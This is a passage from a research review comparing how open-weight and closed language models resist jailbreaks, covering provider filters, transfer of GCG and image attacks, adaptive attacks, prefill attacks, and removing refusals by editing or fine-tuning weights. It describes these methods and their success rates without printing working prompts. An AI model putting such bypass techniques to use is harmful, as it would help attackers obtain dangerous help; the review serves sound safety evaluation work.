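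Anthropic's tests provide the clearest evidence, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights. On ExploitBench, which falls within a domain the filters cover, Fable 5's filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. Mythos 5, without the filters, gained full control of the target software in more than half of the benchmark's test environments.

Tests across a wider range of harms show almost no difference between the two. The tests include single harmful requests in 16 policy areas and longer conversations in which an automated user tries to steer the model towards harm.

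| Share of safe or appropriate responses | Mythos 5, no filters | Fable 5, filters on | Fable 5, filters and website's system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single harmful requests, 16 policy areas | 97.1% | 96.9% | 98.5% |
| Conversations about child safety | 89% | 88% | 96% |
| Conversations about suicide and self-harm | 54% | 58% | 96% |

The first row is weak evidence, because Mythos 5 already responded safely to 97% of the requests and filters could have added three points at most. The row on suicide and self-harm is more informative, because filters could have added up to 46 points. The difference was four points, well within the margin of error of about 14. Adding the system prompt used on Claude's website raised the score to 96%. A closed service can therefore be much safer than its bare model in an area that its classifiers don't cover, because of another system-level safeguard.

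In these results, the effect of Fable's filters is concentrated in the domains they cover, which supports part of the prediction. The results don't show what happens to the gap with open-weight models, because Anthropic didn't test any.

Evidence from biology suggests that a filter alone can create such a gap. In Marshall and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 26-point lead over the open-weight gpt-oss-120b appeared only after Google's API began refusing hazardous questions. The tests used plain questions rather than jailbreaks, so the change in jailbreak resistance could have been larger or smaller.

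However, the gap remains outside the domains that filters usually cover. Many of the harmful tasks in Chen and colleagues' test of agents looked like ordinary office work, yet DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a much higher attack success rate than two closed OpenAI models.

Some of the best-known tests can't show how much of the gap comes from filters because they concentrate on the harms that filters cover. FAR.AI's leaderboard, which showed large differences among four closed services, tested only chemical, biological and cyber attacks. Artificial Analysis's safety index leaves out manipulation and data privacy and concentrates on harms such as weapons and hacking, where filters should make the largest difference.

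A better test would run the same attacks on open and closed models, in domains that filters cover and domains they don't, and compare the open-closed gap in each. It would also need to account for differences unrelated to filters. Arena's open-weight agents had no provider filters but still complied with cyberattack requests about 39% less often than with fraud requests, so the same drop in a closed model would not be evidence of a filter's effect. If filters matter in Arena's planned test of closed models, the drop from fraud to cyberattacks should be larger than 39%.

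## How much of the gap is attacks failing to transfer?

Failed transfer can account for almost an entire gap. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, built a jailbreak on the open-weight chatbot Vicuna that worked there on 98% of new harmful requests. When they replayed similar jailbreaks on the closed model Claude 2, only 2.1% of requests succeeded. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, designed an attack for Claude 2 and reported a 100% success rate. But comparisons across many models usually mix several kinds of attack, and failed transfer explains much less of their gaps.

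### Why testers build attacks on open models

An automated attack usually starts with a poor prompt and improves it over many rounds. The attacker needs to know which failed attempts came closer to working, and a refusal gives almost no information about that. Someone with the weights can compute the probability of every possible next token and the gradients, which show how a change to the prompt would alter those probabilities. Closed services don't provide gradients, and only some of them provide any probabilities.

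The search also takes many queries. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), the gradient-based attack GCG runs for 500 rounds of 512 queries each, a total of 256,000 queries to produce one short string of text. On a closed service, fees and account bans would probably stop the search long before it finished.

Testers therefore often build an attack on an open-weight model (the source) and replay it on a closed one (the target). The result depends on how firmly the target refuses and how closely it resembles the source. Chouldechova and colleagues treat direct and transfer attacks as different conditions in a threat model, so the success rates of the two kinds of attack estimate different things.

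Suppose attacks built on an open model succeed there at a rate *D*(open) and succeed on a closed model at a rate *T*. If the tester could also build attacks on the closed model, with the same method and effort, they would succeed at some rate *D*(closed). The observed gap then splits into two parts:

*D*(open) − *T* = [*D*(open) − *D*(closed)] + [*D*(closed) − *T*]

The first bracket is the difference in robustness when each model faces attacks made for it. The second is the loss from transfer. Suppose attacks made for each model succeed 90% of the time on the open model and 80% on the closed one, while transferred attacks succeed 30% of the time on the closed one. The tester would see a gap of 60 points, of which 10 came from robustness and 50 from failed transfer. A tester with only the 90% and the 30% couldn't work out this split. Measuring *D*(closed) requires access that closed services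 withhold, which is why testers resorted to transfer.

### Very uneven results in 2023

Zou and colleagues introduced GCG, which became famous because it transferred to commercial chatbots. They built strings of text using 25 harmful requests and two families of open-weight models, Vicuna and Guanaco. They then added the strings to 388 other requests and sent these to closed models.

| Closed target | Plain request | String built on Vicuna | String built on Vicuna and Guanaco | Any of four strings |
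|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0% | 31.7% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude Instant 1 | 0% | 2.6% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

Claude Instant 1 looked very robust against the string built on Vicuna alone, which had an attack success rate (ASR) of 2.6%. Building the string on Guanaco as well raised the ASR to 37.6%, although Claude itself had not changed. The PaLM 2 figures are not quite comparable with the others, because the team allowed PaLM 2 eight responses to each prompt and the other models one.

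Success on the closed models rose for roughly the first half of the search's 500 rounds and then declined, while the string's fit to the source models kept improving slightly. Zou and colleagues saw this as a sign of overfitting, where the string becomes too specialised to the models used to build it.

Claude 2's rate of 2.1% could have been low because the model was robust, because it was unlike Vicuna and Guanaco, or because a filter blocked the attacks. The team noticed what appeared to be a content filter on Claude's chat website, though not on its API.

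### Studies in which transfer failed

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested whether GCG strings transfer among 13 open-weight models. They measured how much each string raised the ASR above the rate for the plain request. Strings built on Vicuna and Guanaco produced an average rise of zero on one Llama 2 model, one Gemma model and one Starling model. Strings didn't reliably transfer between the 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 in either direction. If one of those two versions had been closed, a tester who replayed strings built on the other could have mistaken the failure to transfer for an advantage of closed models.

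GCG often did badly even without transfer. Strings built directly on the larger Llama 2 raised that model's ASR by only four points on average. All the models that resisted had received preference training, while models trained only to imitate example answers, such as Vicuna, were much easier to attack. A study that builds its attacks on Vicuna and reports the success rate there is therefore using an unusually vulnerable open model as its starting point.

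Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They drew no conclusions from either result because OpenAI might have patched the models against these strings and because they couldn't know which filters or system prompts were running.

Transfer was even rarer for images. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) studied more than 40 open-weight models that accept images as well as text. They used gradients to alter an image until a model that saw it would help with harmful requests. This worked on every model they attacked, but the images had little or no effect on other models, even when they had built one image to work on eight models at once.

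The exceptions were three near-copies of the source, which shared its starting weights and differed only in having extra training data. On these, the image raised the average harmfulness score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the source. The team also continued training the source model on the same data. By the end, the model scored about 40% when attacked with an image built on the earlier version, not far above the 30% or so it scored without an attack, although nobody had tried to make it safer. A provider that regularly updates a closed model could also lower the success rate of old attacks without intending to.

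### What newer tests found

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, built attacks on Llama 2 7B for 50 harmful requests and replayed them on several GPT models and large open-weight models. The attacks transferred least to an open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Any filters OpenAI was running could only have reduced the attacks' success on the GPT models.

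The team credits Meta's extensive safety training for the low transfer, and a comparison with Hermes 3 supports this. Hermes 3 starts from the same base model as Llama 3.1 405B, but its developers fine-tuned it without regard to safety, and the attacks transferred to it better. Still, low transfer doesn't guarantee robustness to attacks designed for the model. The team's best direct attack on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 succeeded on 97% of requests. The 405B model might have held up better, but the team didn't attack it directly.

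Transferred attacks can also work better on the target than on the source. Boreiko and colleagues restricted some attacks to more natural-looking text. This made the attacks much less effective on Llama 2 7B, but they remained effective on most of the other models.

Dumitrescu, Lek and colleagues (2026) found much higher transfer rates in the most recent of these studies, *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries*. They wrote jailbreaks with an open-weight diffusion language model, which fills in a whole passage over repeated passes instead of writing from left to right. They used the model's internals to guide the search, without querying the targets. They then tried up to five jailbreaks per request and used a safety classifier from Alibaba's Qwen team to judge whether any had worked.

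| Target | Weights | ASR, 1,000 requests | ASR, 100 other requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Open | 86.9% | 93% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Open | 86.8% | 89% |
| Phi-3 Mini | Open | 82.9% | 84% |
| Llama 3 8B | Open | 77.1% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Probably open | 76.6% | 71% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Open | 74.5% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Closed | 74.3% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Closed | 71.4% | 68% |
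| GPT-5.4 Nano | Closed | 69.9% | 57% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Closed | 52.4% | 32% |

Dumitrescu and colleagues list DeepSeek-V4-Flash as proprietary. This is probably a mistake, because DeepSeek has published the weights of V4-Pro, from the same generation, and of the later V4.1 Flash. If V4-Flash is counted as open, the four remaining closed targets are all smaller, cheaper versions of their makers' models. The open-weight models in the table then average 81% on the larger set of requests and the closed models 67%, a gap of 14 points. On the smaller set, the averages are 81.5% and 57%.

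The team didn't build attacks on the closed models for comparison, so those gaps could come from better training, filters or failed transfer. Its tests of simpler versions of the method show how much a transfer rate depends on the attacker. On a sample of 100 requests, the simplest version succeeded on 23% against the closed Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 6% against the open-weight Llama 3 8B. With the full method, the rates were 84% and 86%. A tester who used only the simplest version would have concluded that the closed model was easier to jailbreak.

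### Why an attack works on a model it has never met

Researchers have proposed several reasons for transfer, and the evidence for them varies in strength.

Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, so it may have picked up some of ChatGPT's weaknesses. Zou and colleagues suggest that this is why their attacks worked so well on GPT-3.5. Their figures only partly support this. The attack string built on Vicuna alone had almost the same success rate on GPT-3.5 (34.3%) as on GPT-4 (34.5%), and the rate was higher on GPT-3.5 only when the team added Guanaco or combined several strings. A better test, which they proposed, would be to train similar copies of other models and see whether transfer improved.

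Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, ran a version of that test on open-weight models. They trained a source model to imitate a target from a different family, using only the target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. In all three pairs of models they tried, jailbreaks that were strong on the source then worked better on the target, whether they were ready-made or built on the source. The target's weights didn't change, so the higher ASR came entirely from a better source.

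An attacker could in principle do the same with a closed model by collecting its ordinary answers, which would attract less attention than thousands of harmful requests. The team didn't test any closed targets.

**Similar internal representations.** Two models may also share weaknesses because they organise information in similar ways. To measure this similarity, Angell and colleagues gave 10,000 harmless prompts to each of 20 open-weight models and recorded the activations. For each model, they paired every prompt with the 100 others whose activations were closest, which gave a list of one million pairs. The similarity of two models is the number of pairs on both lists divided by the number on either. If 500,000 pairs are on both lists, the similarity is 500,000 / 1,500,000, or 0.33.

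The team then compared how the models responded to 10,329 jailbreak prompts. For highly similar models, a jailbreak's strength on one always predicted well whether it would succeed on the other. For dissimilar models, it did so only sometimes. Imitation training raised similarity, from 0.28 to 0.42 in one pair, and transfer also improved. This is stronger evidence than the correlation alone, but imitation changes a model in many ways at once, and similarity and transfer didn't rise in proportion.

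Zou and colleagues suggest that some transfer may be normal among models trained on similar text, since their attacks worked at least occasionally on models from several companies. Nobody outside the companies can check how much training data closed models share. Shared data is evidently not enough for reliable transfer, because attacks didn't transfer reliably between the two open-weight Llama 2 models that Meade and colleagues tested, even though those models had much of their training in common.

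The evidence that models built from the same weights share weaknesses is firmer. Dumitrescu and colleagues identified the small set of units most closely linked to refusal in Qwen2.5. This set overlapped by 31% and 42% with those of two diffusion models built from Qwen2.5's weights, and not at all with those of two unrelated models. When the units identified in Qwen2.5 were disabled in one of its descendants, that model's ASR rose from 7.0% to 86.3%. Disabling them required altering the weights, so the result doesn't show that a prompt would transfer equally well.

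Whether an attack transfers also depends on its type. In tests on image classifiers, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) found that changes to the input image could transfer between models, while changes to a model's internal representations mostly didn't. This may help explain Schaeffer and colleagues' results. A vision-language model converts a picture into internal vectors before its language component processes it, so an image attack may depend more on one model's internals than a text attack does.

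### Patching the attacks everyone knows

A provider can lower its score on a static test by training the model or a filter to block the test's attacks, even if new attacks work as well as before. Zou and colleagues told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about their results before publication and expected their printed examples to stop working. Boreiko and colleagues also expect ready-made jailbreaks to be short-lived.

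Sometimes the provider changes only the API. Two earlier attacks on OpenAI's models depended on a setting that let users influence the model's word choices and observe the effect on its probabilities. According to Andriushchenko and colleagues, both attacks stopped working after OpenAI changed how the setting worked. A tester who replayed them would have recorded a large improvement, even though the model was no better at refusing.

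R2D2, an open-weight research model, shows what can happen when developers train a model to resist one specific attack, in this case GCG. The best earlier attack on R2D2 had an ASR of 61%, but Andriushchenko and colleagues found that the model was very sensitive to a different kind of prompt and reached 100%. Nasr and colleagues had a similar result with RPO, a defence that adds text optimised against known attacks to the prompt. Two new attacks got past RPO on 98% and 96% of requests.

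Patching probably widens the open-closed gap as a benchmark ages, because patches to a closed service reach every user at once while downloaded weights keep their old weaknesses. Developers of open-weight models can patch new releases but don't always, as FAR.AI found with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

### Replayed and adapted attacks on the same target

The clearest way to see what a replayed attack misses is to compare it with one that somebody has adapted to the same target.

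| Target | Replayed attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 2.1% (Zou and colleagues) | 100% (Andriushchenko and colleagues) |
| GPT-3.5 | 86.6% (Zou and colleagues) | 100% (Andriushchenko and colleagues) |
| Ten open-weight models behind a filter | 0% (Boreiko and colleagues) | 82% (Boreiko and colleagues) |
| An AI agent with one of two prompt-based defences | As low as 1% (Nasr and colleagues) | Above 95% (Nasr and colleagues) |

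The rows for Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 compare studies that used different requests, judges and attack methods, so some of the difference on Claude 2 comes from a better method, not just adaptation. Zou and colleagues also did a small amount of adaptation. One of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, and nearly all the reworded requests succeeded.

Boreiko and colleagues' comparison is cleaner, because the models, requests and judge stayed the same. They put a filter in front of ten open-weight models to block text with high perplexity, a measure of how unusual a sequence of words is, and set it to let through 99.9% of natural text. Without the filter, the strongest attack had succeeded on 89% of requests. The filter stopped all of that attack's prompts. They then restricted the attack to prompts that would pass the filter, and the average success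 rate rose to 82%. A test that used only the original attack would have greatly overstated how well the filter protects the models.

In Andriushchenko and colleagues' main results, adapting attacks to each model, but not to each request, removed the gap between open and closed models. Their attacks succeeded on all 50 harmful requests for each of six open-weight models, including three sizes of Llama 2, and eight closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4 gave the response the highest score for harmfulness.

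The team used whatever access each provider allowed. OpenAI's API revealed some of the model's probabilities, which could guide a search. Anthropic's revealed none, but it let users write the beginning of the model's response, and the team used this feature against every Claude model except Claude 3 Sonnet, for which a prompt transferred from GPT-4 Turbo was enough. A provider could remove either feature without retraining the model.

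Models tied at 100% may still differ in robustness, because the ASR doesn't measure how much searching each attack needed, and the search could run for up to 10,000 steps with up to ten restarts. The judge also made multiple errors in the attacker's favour on Claude 2.1. The results do show that weak attacks partly explain the much lower rates in earlier tests of both closed and open-weight models. For Llama 2 13B, for example, GCG raised the ASR by four points in Meade and colleagues' test and reached 28% in Boreiko and colleagues', while Andriushchenko and colleagues' attack reached 96% to 100%.

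All these models are now old. The strongest recent evidence on adaptive attacks comes from Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They attacked 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. They chose an attack suited to each defence, ran it with plenty of computing power, and got success rates above 90% against most of them. In a competition with more than 500 participants, people succeeded in every scenario the team set, while static attacks succeeded in none.

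The 12 defences cover both jailbreaks and prompt injections, in which an outsider plants instructions in material that an AI system reads. The study shows that a score near zero on static attacks is weak evidence of robustness. The same caution applies to the two closed models with no universal jailbreaks on FAR.AI's leaderboard. The study compared defences, so it doesn't measure the gap between open and closed models.

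The team also found that gradient-based attacks remain unreliable, and it generally recommends methods that work directly with text. Some of these need only the target's replies, so an attacker can adapt them to a closed service. As these methods improve, testers have less reason to rely on transfer.

However, a good transferred attack can evidently beat a poor one that adapts to the target. Dumitrescu and colleagues' transferred jailbreaks succeeded on 83% of requests to Gemini 2.0 Flash. In an earlier study, PAIR, an older method that rewrites its prompts in response to the target's replies, succeeded on 37%. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different studies.

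### How much of the published gaps this explains

Failed transfer probably accounts for a minor part of Zhou and colleagues' 21-point gap. Their averages cover 11 attack methods, including GCG, which they could have used on the two GPT models only by transfer. GCG succeeded on an average of 6% of goals for those two models, and its success rates on the eight open-weight models ranged from 10% to 94%. If all 11 methods count equally, GCG contributes between one and seven of the 21 points, depending on the rates for the open-weight models between those extremes. Some of that contribution may reflect a real difference in robustness. Any other transferred attacks among the 11 would add to the part of the gap that failed transfer could explain.

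Failed transfer doesn't explain the 27-point gap in the poetry study, because the poems were written by hand rather than found by a search on an open-weight model. It also doesn't explain DeepSeek-V4-Pro's higher attack success rate in Chen and colleagues' test of agents, because the team had refined its attacks against a closed OpenAI model.

### A failed transfer still costs the attacker something

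Someone who wants harmful help from a closed service can't download the model and attack it directly. If the available jailbreaks don't transfer, the attacker has to develop a new one, pay for queries and risk losing accounts. A low transfer rate is therefore an advantage of the closed service for as long as it lasts, even if the model's own refusals are no better than an open model's.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately assume an attacker with a large amount of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence can be broken at all. They don't consider a defence secure if it can be broken in 24 hours on a cluster of GPUs. This is a sensible standard for a defence against a government or a well-funded criminal group, but many people who try jailbreaks have neither the equipment nor the skill for such attacks.

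Boreiko and colleagues measured how much computation it takes to attack one model, Llama 2 7B. Without a filter, their best attack succeeded on 90% of 50 requests and typically took about 3.4 × 10^16 arithmetic operations. Their perplexity filter lowered the success rate to 62% and increased the computation by half. A filter that used the model's own measure of perplexity gave the same 62%, but the attack then took about seven times as much computation as with no filter. Even then, a chip that performs 10^14 operations per second, a modest rate for current data-centre hardware, would finish in about 40 minutes.

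The resources needed to attack a current closed service are harder to estimate, and skilled labour may matter more than computing. Experts at the UK AI Security Institute, for example, needed a few hours to develop a jailbreak for Claude Fable 5. But if the jailbreak leaks, anyone can copy it with almost no effort until the provider blocks it.

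## Should open weights be tested bare, filtered or altered?

Each kind of test suits a different user. Customers of a careful hosting company use a filtered model, people who download the weights and change nothing use a bare one, and a determined attacker can make an altered one.

How open weights are tested can decide whether a model looks safe. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. When the testers started its answer with the same short text each time, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests.

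### What the weights add to an attacker's access

| Kind of access | Open weights on a private machine | Closed service |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the answer | Always possible | Some APIs allow it |
| Sampling settings and number of tries | Any settings, at the cost of computing time | The provider decides which settings to offer and charges for each request |
| Changing the weights | Always possible | Some providers have sold fine-tuning, with limits on the training data |
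| Reading gradients and activations | Always possible | Not available |
| Monitoring and bans | None | The provider can watch for misuse and close accounts |
| Later fixes | The user can keep the old version | The provider can impose them on everyone |

The first three rows describe a difference of degree. When Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked Claude models in 2024, Anthropic's API let users write the start of the model's response. *Security Stress Test* used the same feature on DeepSeek's official API. *Prefill-level Jailbreak* (2025) studied such attacks on 14 models without using their weights, and the adaptive versions succeeded more than 99% of the time on several models.

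Open and closed models differ more sharply in monitoring, bans and later fixes. OpenAI acknowledges in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that it can't add protections or revoke access after release. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Kimi K3.1 Pro launched through the company's own apps and API, with the weights to follow by 4 November 2026. Until it published the weights, Moonshot could monitor, patch or withdraw the model as a closed provider can. Afterwards it could do so only on its own service.

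However, not everyone has the hardware to run the largest open-weight models. The weights of gpt-oss-120b fit on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, but Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion parameters. At 4.25 bits each, the size of most gpt-oss-120b parameters, its weights alone would fill about 20 such chips. An attacker without that many chips would have to rent them or use a hosting company, which might not offer every kind of access in the table.

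### When the attacker writes the start of the answer

A language model writes one token at a time. It chooses each token from a probability distribution that depends on the request, *x*, and on the tokens already in the answer:

P(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

Safety training often works by making a refusal very likely in the first few tokens after a harmful request. If the attacker supplies the first *k* tokens, the model starts generating at token *k* + 1, as though it had already begun to comply, which makes a refusal less likely.

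In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested 23 ways of writing the opening of a model's response, using open-weight models from six developers. They used 179 harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. With five versions of each opening, every request got 115 tries. They also sent each request 115 times without an opening, so the number of tries can't explain any difference in success rates. A response counted as a success only if two automated judges both rated it harmful enough.

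Without a written opening, an updated version of DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful help at least once on 83% of requests, while most of the other recent large models refused more reliably. With all the openings available, attack success rates were close to 100% for nearly every model, and the lowest was 75%, for Qwen3-Next Thinking. Larger models were generally no harder to attack than smaller ones from the same family.

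These comparisons show how little protection a model's refusals give against this attack, but they don't isolate the effect of the extra access. The baseline in each is a plain request, so a jailbreak that used only the prompt might have raised the rate too. The public jailbreak described earlier did so on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In the same test, *Security Stress Test*, an attack that wrote the start of the answer was no more successful and took about 150 minutes, ten times as long as the jailbreak. To measure the effect of the extra access, a tester would need to compare the best attacks with and without it, on the same model and with the same effort.

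The result also depends on which part of the response the attacker writes. For gpt-oss-120b, openings placed in the model's reasoning succeeded on 25% of requests, while those placed in the final answer succeeded on at least 99%. But the second method skipped the reasoning, and the model's score on a mathematics test fell from 96.2% by 10 to 54 percentage points, depending on the opening. An opening tailored to the model succeeded on 92.2% of requests and lowered the score by only about five points. The loss of reasoning ability would be a problem for an attacker who needs help with a difficult technical problem, though perhaps not for one who wants facts.

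Several of the other models wrote harmful instructions in their reasoning and then refused in the final answer. Struppek and colleagues counted these responses as successful attacks, which makes sense for downloaded weights because the attacker can read everything the model writes. On a service that hides the reasoning, the attacker would see only the refusal.

### When the attacker alters the weights

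People can remove a model's refusals by training it further or by editing the weights directly. Struppek and colleagues tested edited versions of three models without writing any openings. The attack success rate (ASR) was 98.3% for gpt-oss-120b, 91.6% for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 78.2% for Qwen3-Next Thinking. These rates were about the same as for the original models with every opening available.

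The responses differed more in quality than in ASR. A language model compared pairs of harmful responses and rated those from the original gpt-oss-120b, with the opening of each response already written, as better in 86.9% of cases. For the two Qwen models, it rated the edited version's responses as better in 85.8% and 92.2% of cases. Altering the weights therefore gives some attackers better answers, even when it hardly changes the ASR.

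Once a model refuses almost nothing, its ASR reveals little about the danger it poses. A tiny model that complies with every request but gets the chemistry wrong could score as high as an expert one. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, therefore combine willingness with knowledge:

effective dangerous capability = compliance rate × accuracy

The compliance rate is the share of dangerous requests that the model answers. Accuracy is the model's score on a multiple-choice test of related knowledge, with questions harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. The "safety gap" is how much the combined score changes when someone removes the safeguards, so it compares two versions of the same model.

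The team tested Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests, and the altered ones with up to 95%. Accuracy ranged from about 55% for the smallest model to 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. The following calculation assumes compliance of 5% before and 95% after for both models:

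| Model | Accuracy | Score before | Score after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 55% | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| 405 billion parameters | 85% | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

The two models look almost equally safe with their refusals intact, but the larger one has more knowledge, so it is more dangerous than the smaller one once refusals are removed. Dombrowski and colleagues found the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Their training set for removing refusals contained only 51 harmful requests with answers, so removal doesn't require a large collection of dangerous material.

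The score is only a rough measure of danger. Each question has four options, so a model that guessed at random and complied 95% of the time would score about 0.24. Choosing the right option is also easier than guiding someone through a laboratory procedure. Altering models through further training typically lowered the quality of their answers to harmless questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models, while direct editing had little effect.

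### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to estimate how dangerous a capable attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch.

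The team first rewarded the 120-billion-parameter model for complying with unsafe requests. This cut refusals to nearly zero without harming the model's general abilities. The team then trained it further on biology, with a web browser, and separately on hacking exercises.

The released model scored zero on a set of written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. The altered version scored above the human experts on those questions, but still below them at finding errors in laboratory protocols. A bare test with plain requests would have recorded only the zero.

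OpenAI also compared the altered model with a version of its closed o3 model that had no refusals, which gives an upper limit on what an attacker could get by jailbreaking o3. The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the rest. On four outside tests, it performed about as well as o3. An attacker with full access to the open model would therefore have gained little over one who had completely jailbroken the closed model, though altering the open model is much surer to succeed than completely jailbreaking the closed one.

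The altered gpt-oss was also generally the most capable of the open-weight models in the biology tests, though often by a small margin. Wallace and colleagues didn't give the other models the same training, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to what attackers could already get. That supports OpenAI's conclusion that the release added little risk. But OpenAI was testing its own product, and the comparison applies to the models available in August 2025.

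A developer can also try to limit what a model can do after someone removes its refusals. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of several kinds of biology data in gpt-oss's training. This had no clear effect. The model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training data had not been cut in this way. Moonshot took a related approach and reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Evaluators would have to test what the altered model can do to learn whether this worked, because neither a bare ASR nor a high ASR after alteration would show it.

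### Three comparisons

A tester who wants to compare an open-weight model with a closed one has at least three reasonable options.

| Comparison | What the tester does | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same interface | Sends both models the same inputs, with the same settings and number of tries | Which one resists the same attacks better? |
| Common deployment | Uses each model the way most people use it, with whatever filters are normally present | What could a typical user obtain? |
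| All available access | Alters the open weights and uses every feature the closed provider offers | What could a determined attacker obtain? |

Testing both models through the same interface gives the attacker the same tools, but the defences may still differ. If the closed provider's filters are on, the test compares an open model alone with a closed model plus its filters. Using the same interface also leaves out the extra access that makes downloaded weights attractive to an attacker.

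A common-deployment test requires the tester to know how people use the open model, and different hosts may run it differently. OpenAI called its gpt-oss document a "model card" instead of a "system card" because it expected other people to build the model into many different systems. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested Kimi K3 on its maker's service with a filter and on another company's service without one. The model used its reasoning mode only on the first service, so a difference between the results could come from the filter, the reasoning or both.

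Testing with all available access needs a limit on effort, since almost any model will fail if the attacker has unlimited time. It also needs a measure of capability, because a closed model that is harder to jailbreak could still give a successful attacker more help. According to NIST, the UK and US government institutes that tested Kimi K3 found that its safeguards allowed help with developing exploits. But on a simulated attack on a company network, the model reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models.

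Artificial Analysis' convention of comparing closed services with bare open weights falls between the second and third comparisons. It represents an attacker who avoids a host's filters but doesn't change the model.

### The same two models, with different gaps

Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025), in *Illusory Safety*, tested an open-weight DeepSeek model, R1-Distill-Llama-70B, and three closed models whose providers let customers fine-tune them. These included OpenAI's GPT-4o. A judge scored responses for harmfulness, which combines whether the model complied with how specific and convincing its answer was. The published scores put these limits on the gap:

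| What the tester does | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | GPT-4o | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends plain requests to both | 6% or less | 6% or less | At most 6 points, in either direction |
| Fine-tunes only the open model | Over 80% | 6% or less | More than 74 points |
| Fine-tunes both | Over 80% | Over 80% | Less than 20 points, in either direction |

The second row compares the open model's score after fine-tuning with GPT-4o's score before fine-tuning. A tester who assumed that only open weights can be altered would get this result. In the first and third rows, both models get equal access, and the gap is small or absent. The two original models are the same in every row.

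Murphy and colleagues say that a simple output filter would have protected the closed models from their attack. If OpenAI had added one, the gap in the third row could have become very large again, even with GPT-4o itself no better at refusing. The providers tried to block harmful training data to varying degrees, but the team got around those checks. These services date from February 2025, so the figures don't show what customers can do with a closed model now.

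The scores after fine-tuning also need checking by hand. One altered version of the DeepSeek model scored over 93%, but the team found that it had stopped reasoning and gave much worse answers. The team therefore reported a different version, which usually gave detailed answers.

Changing how a model is deployed can also reverse the gap. In Chen and colleagues' test of agents, gpt-oss-120b looks 12 points better than GPT-5.2 when both use OpenAI's harness, but 8 points worse when GPT-5.2 uses OpenClaw instead.

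### Is it fair to leave the filters off?

The case for testing bare weights is that nobody can force a private user to run a filter. The nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and found that it refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks. As The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* points out, Z.ai can protect only its own hosted service, so a test that included its filters would show little about what a private user could do.

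This argument is sound, but it also applies to the model's refusals. Someone who can run the weights privately can get around them by writing the start of the answer, which Struppek and colleagues say takes very little code, or by downloading a version that somebody else has altered. A bare test that uses only prompts can therefore understate what a determined attacker could get.

Bare tests still show how well a developer trained a model to refuse. They also reflect how the model behaves for people who download it and use it as it comes, some of whom may give up after a refusal. But a bare ASR is a poor estimate of the worst case. Treating it as one is riskiest for the most safety-conscious developers, because their models can do very well on a bare test and still become dangerous after alteration.

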